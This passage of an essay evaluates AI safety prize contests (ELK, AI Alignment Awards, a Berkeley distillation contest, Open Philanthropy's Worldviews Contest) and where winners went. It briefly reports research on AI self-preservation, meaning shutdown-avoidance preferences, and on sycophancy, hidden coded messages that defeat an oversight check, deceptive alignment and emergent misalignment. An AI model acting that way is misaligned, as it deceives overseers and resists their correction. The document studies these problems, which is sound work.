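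Most of the 197 proposals came later, before the deadline on 15 February, and ARC paid out $274,000 in total. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC was surprised by how many submissions it received and how good they were, but most explored approaches that it had also considered, and they converged more than it had expected. Of the 29 successful entries named in the results, 16 rest on the same idea, rewarding the reporter for giving answers that are useful to another AI.

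That much duplication is a poor return for someone buying ideas, but it is less of a problem for an employer, who can compare how carefully many people tackled the same question. The popular idea fails if the reporter hides coded messages to the other AI in its choice of words. Entries that fell to this simple trick earned only an honourable mention. Entrants who closed the loophole, for example by allowing only a small set of possible answers, earned at least $5,000. To counter their proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its messages in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it did not have time to correct.

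The final list has 32 names. It includes Karnofsky, who could not take the money, and omits Viteri and Mandel, whom ARC had already announced as winners. Excluding him and adding them gives 33 winners. ARC gave no affiliations, so the table relies on what the winners were doing elsewhere.

| Position at entry | Winners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Beth Barnes, Abram Demski, Jacob Hilton, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar, Mary Phuong, Carl Shulman, Nate Thomas, Vikrant Varma | 9 |
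| Earlier prize-winning work on alignment, income unclear | John Maxwell | 1 |
| Working in another field | Adam Jermyn, Sam Marks | 2 |
| Unclear | P and 20 others | 21 |

Krakovna, Kumar, Phuong and Varma worked at DeepMind, Demski at MIRI and Hilton at OpenAI. Thomas ran Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley, and Shulman had been writing about the risks of AI for more than a decade. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, an announcement from that spring for the training programme now called MATS, lists Barnes as a mentor. At least 27% of the winners were therefore insiders, compared with 57% (8 of 14) for the Alignment Prize. The true share could be far higher, since some of the 21 winners whose backgrounds are unclear had probably worked on alignment before.

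Demski and Maxwell had won the Alignment Prize, so they count as repeat winners. Maxwell and Kumar had already received money from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for this same problem. When the contest opened, ARC gave a total of $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four people who had made proposals before any prize was offered. One of the four, commenting on ARC's first results, said that an earlier comment by Viteri had roughly doubled their chances of having the idea. They attributed half of the idea to the two comments together, split that half equally between themselves and Viteri, and asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the prize.

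### Whom ARC hired

*ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* lists Christiano, Xu and Hilton as the Alignment Research Center's permanent theory team in June 2023, about 16 months after the contest closed. ARC had wanted one or two more researchers. It had added one, Hilton, who had won prizes for two separate entries.

Hilton's move is weak evidence of the contest's success, because he was already an AI researcher. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* describes a doctorate in set theory followed by work at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and may well have known of him already. Hilton also didn't move quickly, as he was still publishing work with OpenAI colleagues in October 2022, eight months after the contest deadline. The contest may have shown both sides that he enjoyed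 this kind of research and was good at it, but neither has said publicly that it led to the job.

Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, joined ARC too. She led a team there that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and the team later became the independent organisation METR. Testing models is very different from the pen-and-paper reasoning that the contest rewarded, so her entry is unlikely to have been the main evidence that she could do the job.

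Other people came to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) without winning a prize. Eric Neyman, who does not appear among the prize-winners, co-wrote ARC's main paper of 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). He gives his background as a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Columbia (*Eric Neyman*). In 2022 ARC also offered internships of one to three months at $15,000 a month, open to students and to people considering a change of career. One researcher recalled on ARC's blog in 2025 having first come as an intern in 2022.

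In 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Only Hilton is on the list of winners, though some of the others may have entered and lost, or received one of the 24 honourable mentions, whose recipients ARC did not name. Lecomte came from computational complexity at Stanford, according to MATS's *Victor Lecomte*.

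When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) next hired, in 2023, it used a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a phone call and a day on site instead of another contest. It also took on visiting researchers for one to three months as a trial for permanent posts, and expected to keep about half of them. By then it needed people with stronger theoretical training, because its research had run into concrete mathematical problems. ARC still considered prizes appropriate for a few unusually difficult and well-defined problems, but the purpose of such prizes is to get solutions rather than to find staff.

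The contest could still easily have been worth the money for ARC if it led to even one better hiring decision. ARC was offering salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so the whole prize fund would have paid one researcher for between eight months and two years. But there is no clear case of the contest finding someone whom nobody in the field had heard of and who then got a job at ARC.

### Where the newcomers went

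The newcomers with the most visible careers ended up working elsewhere. When Sam Marks won, he was working on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory, for a doctorate he finished in May 2023. By April 2022 he was posting about alignment on LessWrong, and one of his first posts there was about ELK. That summer he was one of 31 fellows at MATS, and in December he posted an update on student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. His next job was a postdoctoral position at Northeastern University, where he studied the inner workings of language models (*Samuel Marks*). He now leads a team at Anthropic that works on honesty and oversight (MATS, *Sam Marks*).

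Marks won $20,000 in the first evaluation, started posting within about three months and joined the MATS training programme soon afterwards. The contest may have brought him into the field, but the timing fits equally well with a mathematician who was already interested in alignment and would have applied to MATS anyway. In his own short account of the change, Marks says he hopes understanding these systems will help with aligning them, and he doesn't mention a prize. An award from Christiano may still have helped his application, since ARC was one of the handful of organisations from which MATS drew its mentors that summer.

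Jermyn was an astrophysicist who modelled the evolution of stars. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* says he was a fellow at the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, from 2019 to 2022, and then an independent researcher on AI interpretability and safety. He entered the contest with Nicholas Schiefer during the fellowship or just after it. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* lists him at Anthropic. An established scientist doesn't usually leave his field for a few thousand dollars, so he was probably already considering a move, and the contest gave him a problem to try.

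Hoagy Cunningham, whose background at the time is unclear, later became a MATS fellow. He is the first author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues), an attempt to break a model's internal activity into pieces people can understand. The paper has more than 1,000 citations.

These three stand out because they did well, and there is more public information about well-known people. Most of the 21 people whose outcomes are unclear could have returned to their previous lives without outsiders noticing. If the contest did recruit Marks or Jermyn, Anthropic benefited more than ARC. That might bother an organisation with two researchers and a vacancy, but not a funder trying to help the whole field.

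### People who never won

Some of the people ARC was worried about expressed hesitation in the discussion of Karnofsky's appeal. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience had thought of two strategies after two hours of reading, but they seemed so easy that the engineer assumed they rested on a misunderstanding and did not want to waste ARC's time with them. Other readers urged the engineer to submit them, and ARC confirmed that it wanted to see them. A software engineer with 15 years' experience and almost no background in machine learning had spent eight hours on the report, was encouraged by how much of it made sense, and planned to take a day off work to look for an idea.

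The contest also let people test themselves without much commitment. One participant, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's first results, had spent a lot of time "fumbling down" what seemed to be blind alleys. They weren't sure whether this reflected their fitness for the field, but they had picked up some basics of modern machine learning. Karnofsky had similarly hoped that, if he failed, he would feel he had seen what was hard about the problem, rather than that he had tried a lot of random things without understanding it.

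Losing entrants got less help than these hopes required. One posted a proposal under the Alignment Research Center's final results that they thought hardly differed from the popular winning idea, and asked where it had gone wrong. ARC's summary covered the main types of proposal and about 90% of submissions, far more than most contests offer, but it didn't explain why each losing proposal fell short.

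The fullest account of the wider effects comes from an entrant who reviewed the ELK report later that year or soon after. The entrant had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and ELK was one of their first encounters with the subject. They recalled that in January and February 2022, people there discussed training strategies over lunch and dinner and held weekend retreats on the problem. For many junior researchers, it was the first chance to find out whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer thought this shared culture had increased the time they themselves spent on alignment and helped them meet collaborators.

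They guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the first evaluation had 25 people for every 30 proposals, and at that rate 197 proposals would mean about 160 entrants. The higher figure would require that for each entrant, about two other people read and argued about the problem without entering, which seems believable given the retreats.

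The reviewer was also somewhat sympathetic to the argument that ELK had reduced independent thinking about alignment. Many newcomers were learning the subject through one organisation's problem, and the report did little to explain how that problem fitted into the rest of the field. People asked the reviewer's circle whether ELK was all of alignment, and what would be left to do if someone solved it. The similarity of the winning entries is only weak evidence for this worry. ARC had thought of most of the same approaches before the contest began, so the problem itself may lead people towards them.

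The reviewer's best example of recruitment is a friend from an effective altruism group at the University of Pennsylvania. In January 2022 the reviewer invited her to Berkeley so they could work on ELK together. She is not among the winners, but she got to know people in AI safety during the visit and ended up moving to Berkeley to train in technical research. By the time of the review she was a research resident at Anthropic, working on ways to oversee models through the reasoning they write out. The reviewer did not know whether or when she would otherwise have had the chance to come, but their best guess was that the invitation had sped up her progress considerably.

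## The AI Alignment Awards and the Berkeley student contest, 2022 to 2023

After the ELK contest, two groups of organisers set out to find people who had never worked on alignment. A student effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a small contest for students only in spring 2022. The AI Alignment Awards opened late that year. Anyone could enter, but the organisers advertised to beginners.

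### An open call aimed at beginners

The Awards posed two questions. The first was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a program trained in mazes where the cheese is always near the top right corner may learn to head for the corner, and still do so after somebody moves the cheese. The second question, the shutdown problem, was how to build a capable AI that lets people turn it off. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts this sort of correction.

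Akash Wasil and the other organisers hoped to find promising researchers, publicise the two problems and get some progress on them. They called people with no experience of alignment research their "main target audience", and asked readers to pass the call on to student mailing lists and smart friends who were good at puzzles. In *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, Wasil's team offered $500 for a way of framing the alignment problem that smart high-school students could follow. This may have been for an early version of the same plan.

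The largest possible prize was $100,000, though the organisers expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants first submitted only 500 words. Akash explained that the organisers would often ask for a longer version of a promising idea, so that people could get feedback before spending much time formalising it or running experiments. Entering should therefore have been less risky than writing a full ELK proposal.

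One researcher who had worked on corrigibility for years was glad to see the contest draw more people to a problem that almost nobody studied, but he found it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays. The rules he had read also said that about ten undergraduate and graduate students would judge the first round. He found the contest less weird once he understood the second stage, and he volunteered to judge.

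A machine-learning researcher worried about the judges' credentials. By a quick count, the four judges named in the call had one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference between them. The researcher predicted that most people in their own lab would conclude that alignment was a concern of people with money and no clue about machine learning, or something similar. The organisers replied that they had picked judges who had thought hard about these two problems, and that there were few such people to choose from. The researcher conceded that none of this mattered if machine-learning researchers weren't the audience.

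The contest doesn't seem to have attracted many experimenters. Judging by their summaries, only one of the seven winning entries reported experiments on AI models, and it came from a team at Anthropic. The judges' backgrounds may have put experimenters off, but the format could also explain this, since an argument fits into 500 words more easily than an experiment.

### Who won

The organisers received 118 submissions. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023) announced the results on 13 July. Ten people shared seven final prizes worth $61,000. The organisers also counted five honourable mentions, at $1,000 each, but listed six: Ram Bharadwaj, Daniel Eth, Leon Lang, Ross Nordby, Jan Betley and one anonymous entrant.

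| Winner | Prize | Question | Winning work | Position at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Shutdown | Theorems on why the problem is hard, and a proposed solution | Philosopher on an AI safety fellowship |
| Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | Misgeneralisation | A mathematical account of how systems latch on to the wrong goal | Independent writer on alignment, income unclear |
| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | Shutdown | A proof that two desirable conditions conflict | Unclear |
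| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 | Shutdown | Using language models to write tests of language models | Anthropic team |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Shutdown | Giving an AI a reason to value being shut down and corrected | Unclear |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Misgeneralisation | Simplified explanations of an AI's workings, trained alongside it | Unclear |
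| Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Misgeneralisation | Predicting what people want from the structure of their values | Doctoral student in philosophy |

Snyder, Nelson, Oitavén de Sousa and de Font-Reaulx may all have been newcomers. If so, newcomers won $28,000, or 46% of the final prize money. This is an upper limit, because any of the four could have had earlier work or funding, but the comparable figure for the Alignment Prize was an eighth. De Font-Reaulx wrote that his ideas would benefit from more integration with the existing alignment literature, as one would expect from someone new to the field.

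The judges sometimes seem to have been grading the person as much as the idea. John Wentworth, one of the three final judges, wrote that Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising, but showed a relatively strong grasp of a part of the problem that people usually understand less well. That reason for awarding $11,000 makes more sense in a talent search than in a contest for solutions.

Snyder's entry shows how a stranger's work can be easy to assess. It considers an AI that is pursuing a goal and that people might shut down. We might want its choices to meet two conditions. If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the better average result. And if one action gives a better result than another both with and without a shutdown, the AI should prefer that action, since otherwise it is accepting a worse result to influence the chance of shutdown.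 Snyder proved that no AI can always meet both conditions without having circular preferences. The invented numbers below produce the same conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Result if shut down | Result if not | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first condition means the AI prefers A to B and C to D. The second means it prefers B to C, because 1 is more than 0 and 10 is more than 9, and D to A for a similar reason. So it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the result to be a useful tool for analysing other people's proposals. A reader can check a proof like this without knowing who wrote it or where they studied, which isn't true of most research agendas.

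### An entry from Anthropic

Perez and his three teammates entered a research paper. They had used language models to generate 154 sets of questions for testing other language models, then looked at how the answers changed with a model's size and training. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down, which was the paper's main link to the shutdown contest.

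They would almost certainly have written the paper anyway. It covers many behaviours besides shutdown, and $6,000 is very little compared with the cost of such a project at an AI company. The award therefore recruited nobody, though the organisers had said they were mainly looking for people new to alignment. An open contest that rewards the best work will tend to produce awards like this, because insiders can enter research their employers have already paid for.

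The award is easier to defend as a payment for research. Progress on the two problems was one of the stated aims, and Richard Ngo, the third final judge, thought the paper got "the ball rolling" on automated tests of important traits. The organisers also hadn't promised a fixed number of prizes, so the team's award may not have deprived a beginner of one.

The organisers withheld the money from Perez because he had been an adviser "to the project", and divided it among the other three. They presumably meant that he had advised the contest, since he was listed first on the entry and would not be described as an adviser to his own paper. Karnofsky went unpaid in the ELK contest for a similar reason. Not paying advisers is a sensible precaution against favouritism, but here it did not help newcomers, because the same team still received the full $6,000.

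The field was small enough that some entrants and judges moved in the same circles. In August 2023, the month after the results, Bergal listed the people choosing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that supports a lot of AI safety work. They included three guest managers with ties to the contest: Daniel Eth, who won an honourable mention, and Thomas Larsen and Lauro Langosco, who both judged the first round. Nothing suggests that Larsen or Langosco favoured Eth. But a programmer with no contacts in the field was competing with someone who would soon be helping to decide which of its projects got funding.

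### Thornley and the shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley received the largest prize and has probably done more with his entry than any other winner. He began with theorems suggesting that, under some innocent-looking assumptions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button or try to get them to press it. An agent can avoid this only by violating at least one of the assumptions. Thornley went through them and chose to drop the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or regards them as exactly equal.

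People often violate this assumption. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may stay torn after the law firm adds $1,000 to its offer, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would then choose law. Thornley wanted an AI to be torn in this way between being shut down sooner and later, so that it would have no reason to give anything up to get either. He proposed to train it by putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for choosing each equally often.

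Soares liked the technical work but wished the entry were "significantly more distilled". Thornley later described *The Shutdown Problem*, an updated account of the solution, as shorter than his contest entry but still pretty long. The 500-word first stage made the contest easy to enter, but first prize still went to work that few beginners could have produced.

The prize did not bring Thornley into AI safety. He finished his doctorate in 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley*, and most of the papers listed there are on population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different people in them. In January 2023 he became a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) had offered fellows a $60,000 grant and a housing stipend for work from January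 to August, and an organiser confirmed to a prospective applicant, in a reply under the announcement, that the post was full-time.

So Thornley was already an insider when the contest closed on 1 May, though perhaps he had been one for only four months. The Center for AI Safety also paid for at least some of the winning work. The first half of his entry became a paper, which the center's *Elliott Thornley* lists as research from the fellowship.

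The contest could still have influenced his choice of problem. He was free to pick among many questions, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*, written after he took a post at MIT, he names the shutdown problem as his main focus so far. But other fellows were interested in the same subject. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* records two drafts on closely related questions by another fellow, Simon Goldstein, in May 2023. Thornley may have picked up the problem from his colleagues, although the contest may also have got them all talking about it.

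Thornley has since described himself as a philosopher who switched to working on AI safety full-time, and he was still posting new alignment research in July 2026. Other people also worked on ideas from his entry. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends the approach against Wentworth and David Lorell's objection that agents with such gaps in their preferences would choose plainly worse strategies. MATS had recruited the paper's author, who was there in summer 2023, but part of the paper's subject came from Thornley's contest entry.

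### Betley and the other winners

Jan Betley won an honourable mention, but he is now better known than most people who won more. According to MATS's *Jan Betley*, he was a software developer for over a decade before he moved to AI safety in 2023. That was the year of the contest, and he was the sort of person the organisers hoped to attract.

The dates make it hard to credit the prize with bringing Betley into the field. In January 2021, almost two years before the contest opened, he asked on LessWrong what to expect from a well-aligned AI. By the time the results came out, he had also finished ARENA, a course that teaches programmers alignment research skills. He posted his final project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a week before the winners were announced. It traced a maze-solving network's mistaken goal to particular parts of the network. Alexander Turner,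 the Alignment Prize winner, had worked on the same network with others.

This project was on goal misgeneralisation, whereas Betley's honourable mention was for the contest's other question, the shutdown problem. Reading about the contest may have drawn him to both, but goal misgeneralisation was a common topic by then, and ARENA gave him mentors and a network to study. In August 2023 he posted a two-minute piece called "Self-shutdown AI", which may have been his entry, since it is about the right length.

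Betley then took part in the Astra Fellowship and joined Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Owain Evans, who runs it, recommends Astra as a good way to join the team and expects to offer some fellows permanent jobs. Betley's MATS biography lists ARENA and Astra but not the prize. Those two programmes are a convincing explanation of how Betley went from programmer to researcher, and the $1,000 prize adds little to it.

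Betley became known for later work. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reported in *Nature* that teaching a language model to write insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment. It resembles the contest's question about misgeneralisation, since in both cases a system learns something broader than, or different from, what its trainers intended. But the finding did not grow out of the short contest entry on shutdown. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, call it "a coincidental discovery" that came out of their previous paper, on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour.

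Less is known about the others. Leon Lang was already doing a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, and later published work on how an AI trained on human feedback can learn to mislead people who see only part of what it does. Ruthenis continued to write about alignment. There is no public evidence that the prize led Snyder, Nelson, Oitavén de Sousa, de Font-Reaulx, Bharadwaj or Nordby to change careers. If it did so for one of them, that would be a greater success for the organisers than either of the two famous winners.

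At least one entrant who didn't win said the contest had been worth it because it forced them to read more about how complex the alignment problem is.

### The Berkeley distillation contest

Soares's complaint about Thornley's entry was common in alignment, where much of the important work is long, hard to follow and not published in journals. Distillation means rewriting such work so that more people can understand it. Wentworth had published an appeal for people to do this, which inspired the Berkeley contest.

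Distillation is a good task for beginners because they don't need an original idea, and they have to learn something properly even if they win nothing. Judges can also compare an entry with the original paper to see whether the entrant understood it. The drawback is that someone can be good at explaining other people's research without being able to do their own.

After removing duplicates and revisions, the organiser had 48 entries from 26 universities. Two judges scored each entry, drawn from a panel of five people who all worked on alignment. They assessed clarity, depth of understanding and originality, among other criteria, and could add as many points as they liked for an unusual strength that the other criteria missed. To avoid penalising entries that had a harsh judge, the organiser divided each score by the average score its judge gave, so 50 points from a judge who averaged 40 became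 1.25.

Seventeen entries won money, from $250 to $2,500, and three more received honourable mentions. More than a third of the entries won something, compared with about a tenth in the AI Alignment Awards. This is closer to the gradual rewards Slepnev had wanted for beginners after the Alignment Prize. An undergraduate can list even a $250 prize on an application.

The organiser also reported how well the advertising worked. Flyers on the Berkeley campus, posted where mathematics and computer science students spend time, brought in nearly half of the entrants. A stall with a banner was useless, partly because students were busy with exams. In an earlier contest, the organiser had no way to contact anyone before the deadline, and so recommended collecting names through an interest form and sending reminders as the deadline approached. Judging also took more time than expected.

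The form shows roughly how many people dropped out, information that few contests provide. It collected 165 names, 30 of them from Berkeley, but only 5 of the 48 entries came from there. That is one entry for every six interested students at Berkeley and about one for every three elsewhere. Flyers and two paid student advertisers may have attracted people who weren't interested enough to spend a weekend on a paper. The comparison is rough because some people may have entered without filling in the form.

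Most of the five Berkeley entrants had had no previous contact with the organiser's group, and one of them won $500. A couple of the new people then joined its summer reading groups or came to its socials. An earlier, smaller contest there had drawn seven entries, two of them from talented computer science students who had never come across AI safety and wanted to learn more. These numbers are small, and joining a reading group is much less of a commitment than starting a career. Still, the organiser knew the local group well enough to tell who was new, so this is more direct evidence of reaching new people than anything the AI Alignment Awards published.

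The strongest Berkeley entries mostly came from people the group already knew. Three of the five entrants, Adam Khoja, Sasha Sato and Yash Dave, won at least $500. If only one of these winners was new to the group, as the organiser's account implies, then both entrants with earlier contact won, and at most one of the other three did. Khoja, who took first prize, was probably one of the two with earlier contact, since the organiser made a point of a newcomer winning $500 and would likely have mentioned it if a newcomer had come first.

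### Where the student winners went

Khoja's entry explained selection theorems, Wentworth's programme for working out what kind of agent a process such as evolution or training will tend to produce. When the organiser asked Wentworth for feedback, he said the winner was at about the right level for MATS. Wentworth was well placed to judge whether someone understood his work, so his feedback is good evidence that the contest could pick out able people. Khoja later co-wrote papers with researchers at the Center for AI Safety.

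Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second for explaining how a single faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, can make an image-recognition system misclassify it. He later worked with Jacob Hilton of ARC, one of the ELK winners, on estimating how likely a language model is to produce very rare outputs. Callum McDougall of Cambridge, who won $500, went on to run ARENA, where Betley did a final project and thanked him for comments on it. Writing course material is a lot like distillation, so McDougall's prize was for work close to his later job. That also makes the prize less likely to have mattered, because someone who enjoys explaining things that much would have found plenty of other occasions to do it.

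None of these three is known to have credited the contest with his choice of career. They attended famous universities with active AI safety or effective altruism groups nearby, and had several other routes into the field. The other $500 winners were Sato and Dave at Berkeley, Jasper Day at Edinburgh, Harrison Gietz at Louisiana State University and Chinmay Deshpande at Harvard. Less is known about what they did later. Gietz's case may be the most informative, since a student in Louisiana had fewer people nearby to introduce him to the subject.

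The organiser saw one way that winning helped. People running events had asked for the winners' details so they could invite them, and others had asked the organiser to recommend promising students for mentoring. A prize gave the organiser evidence to show them. This may have sped up a few careers, even if the students would eventually have reached the same point without it.

### Whether the student rule changed who won

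Restricting a contest to students is a simple way to favour newcomers. Organisers can check student status with a university email address, but they would have to take an entrant's word that they had never received a grant or published on alignment. A student-only rule would have excluded the Anthropic team and the recently graduated Thornley, who together won $22,000 from the AI Alignment Awards.

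But a student-only rule would also have kept out Betley, a software developer in his second decade of work. He was as much an outsider as any undergraduate and probably had more useful skills. Karnofsky had encouraged people like him to enter the ELK contest. If the field is short of experienced people rather than beginners, as the hiring managers Teichman interviewed said, a student-only rule excludes many of the people the field most needs.

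The rule also doesn't guarantee that the entrants are new to the subject. People who filled in the interest form had most often heard about the Berkeley contest through a local effective altruism or AI safety group. Most members of such groups count as newcomers, but someone had already got them interested in the subject before the contest.

It is hard to say how much the rule mattered, because the two contests differed in many other ways. The AI Alignment Awards asked for new ideas on unsolved problems and advertised prizes of up to $100,000, while the Berkeley contest asked for a clear explanation and offered at most $2,500. An Anthropic researcher would probably not have entered the Berkeley contest even if the rules had allowed it. The easier task and smaller prizes may have done as much as the rule to leave room for beginners.

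## The Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023

While the AI Alignment Awards were still inviting entries from beginners, Open Philanthropy opened a contest with much larger prizes. It wanted essays that might change its own views on AI, which guided a lot of its giving, and didn't intend the contest to recruit anyone. Each essay had to address one of two questions. The first was how likely someone is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, meaning roughly an AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The second was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070.

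The foundation offered two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000, so even a third prize was worth more than the largest award in the ELK contest. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. If large prizes attract people from outside the field, this contest should have drawn many of them. Someone with a good argument from another subject could enter by writing it down, without having to design an algorithm or prove a theorem.

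### Writing for one funder

The judges all worked for Open Philanthropy, which kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor essays to any one judge's beliefs. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. Schukraft told entrants in the launch announcement that the foundation's published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views, which gave an advantage to entrants who had already read that work.

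In a comment on the announcement, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel, arguing that effective altruists held strong and unusual views about AI and that like-minded judges would mostly confirm them. Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared some of this worry. He expected most submissions to come from people with the same basic worldview as his colleagues, and he worried that the judges would miss an excellent point because they didn't know the conventions of its field. But he thought outside judges made little sense because the contest aimed to change the foundation's thinking. Several readers agreed that nobody else could say what Open Philanthropy found informative. This is a fair defence of the panel, but it also means the contest was a poor way to reach outsiders.

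The timetable also favoured regular readers of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Thorstad said that foundations usually leave a research prize open for at least six months, but Open Philanthropy took entries for just under 12 weeks, from 9 March to 31 May 2023. Schukraft (2022) had announced the contest on the Forum the previous November, in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, so its readers had the six months that Thorstad wanted.

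It is hard to say who wrote the 135 submissions. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* allowed the organisers to ask entrants about their jobs and education, but answering was voluntary, and the organisers published no such figures with the results. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) lists 19 posts apart from the foundation's own, including pieces by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller and the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, and one written from the perspective of the semiconductor industry. So people from other professions did enter, but the list omits most submissions, including five of the six winners, and everyone on it had at least found the forum.

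### Six winning entries

| Winner | Prize | Position at entry | Argument | First public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Halperin was a doctoral student in economics at MIT; the others' positions are unclear | Low interest rates suggest that markets don't expect powerful AI soon | January 2023 |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Doctoral student in computer science, already writing about alignment | The sudden rise of human abilities is no guide to how AI will develop | April 2023 |
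| David Wheaton | $37,500 | Unclear | Training is very unlikely to produce an AI that fakes good behaviour | February 2023 |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Doctoral student in economics at Stanford | The record of comparable events gives a starting estimate of the risk | May 2023 |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI safety researcher at Oxford | An AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe | Submitted by the end of May 2023 |
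| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Health economist | Most plausible futures are fairly safe, and a few dangerous ones pull up the average risk | October 2022 |

*AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023), the essay on interest rates, is the best example of what another discipline could add. People save to have more to spend later. If they expect AI to make them enormously rich, they have less reason to save, and if they expect it to kill them, they have no reason at all. Either way, they would lend less and interest rates would rise. In a standard model, the real interest rate depends on how much people discount the future and how fast they expect the economy to grow. With ordinary values for the other terms, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, which some people expect from advanced AI, implies 31%. The actual real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%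 at the end of 2022.

Halperin and colleagues concluded that either powerful AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. They estimated that there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone if the markets were wrong. Few alignment researchers could have written the essay, because it required a good knowledge of economic growth theory and bond markets. Halperin had worked for the investment firm AQR before his doctorate, and later said that he used some of what he learned there in his research.

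Bates's entry rests on the idea that the average risk of catastrophe can be much higher than the risk in most possible worlds. If three worlds are equally likely and their risks are 1%, 2% and 27%, the average is 10%, but the risk is 2% or less in two of the three. Bates applied this reasoning to survey estimates for each step on the way to a catastrophe. Readers of Open Philanthropy's forum announcement argued about his use of geometric means, which gave a much lower headline figure than the ordinary average of 9.7%. One thought it was a more serious mistake to treat people's estimates for the different steps as independent, because someone who expects one step to go badly will often expect the others to go badly too.

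### Outsiders to a discipline and outsiders to a community

Someone can be an outsider to the discipline of AI safety or to the community around it. An economist who has never done technical alignment research is an outsider to the discipline and brings different training. A person who doesn't read the forums, know the people or apply to the funders is an outsider to the community, and the field would not otherwise have heard from them.

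The contest did well on the first test. Economists wrote three of the six winning entries and received $112,500, half of the prize money. Pope and Cohen, who had both already published on alignment, together received a third, and Wheaton received the remaining $37,500.

The contest did badly by the second test, since no winning entry clearly came from an outsider. Halperin's CV for the academic job market (Halperin 2023) lists a 2022 fellowship from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to effective altruism. The interest-rate essay also drew on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which shows familiarity with what the judges had been reading. Freitas-Groff had been active in effective altruism for years, and Bates had won a top prize in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. Cohen had commented on the first notice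 of the contest, recommending that reviewers share their comments with entrants and let them reply. Pope was well known on LessWrong for his work with Alexander Turner, the Alignment Prize winner.

Little is publicly known about Wheaton's occupation, but he was familiar with the debate. He thanked Thomas Larsen, a first-round judge in the AI Alignment Awards, for feedback on his essay, and he recommended Pope's posts to another sceptic from his forum profile, DavidW.

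Unsurprisingly, people who knew the community won. To change the judges' minds, an essay had to address what they already believed, which an outsider would first have had to find out. A bond trader who had never heard of effective altruism might have written a better essay about interest rates, but probably wouldn't have known about the $50,000 prize. Zvi Mowshowitz knew about the contest, had helped run the Alignment Prize, and had worked as a trader, but it didn't occur to him to enter his rebuttal of the interest-rate essay. He regretted this once the original had won.

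### Whether the prize prompted the essays

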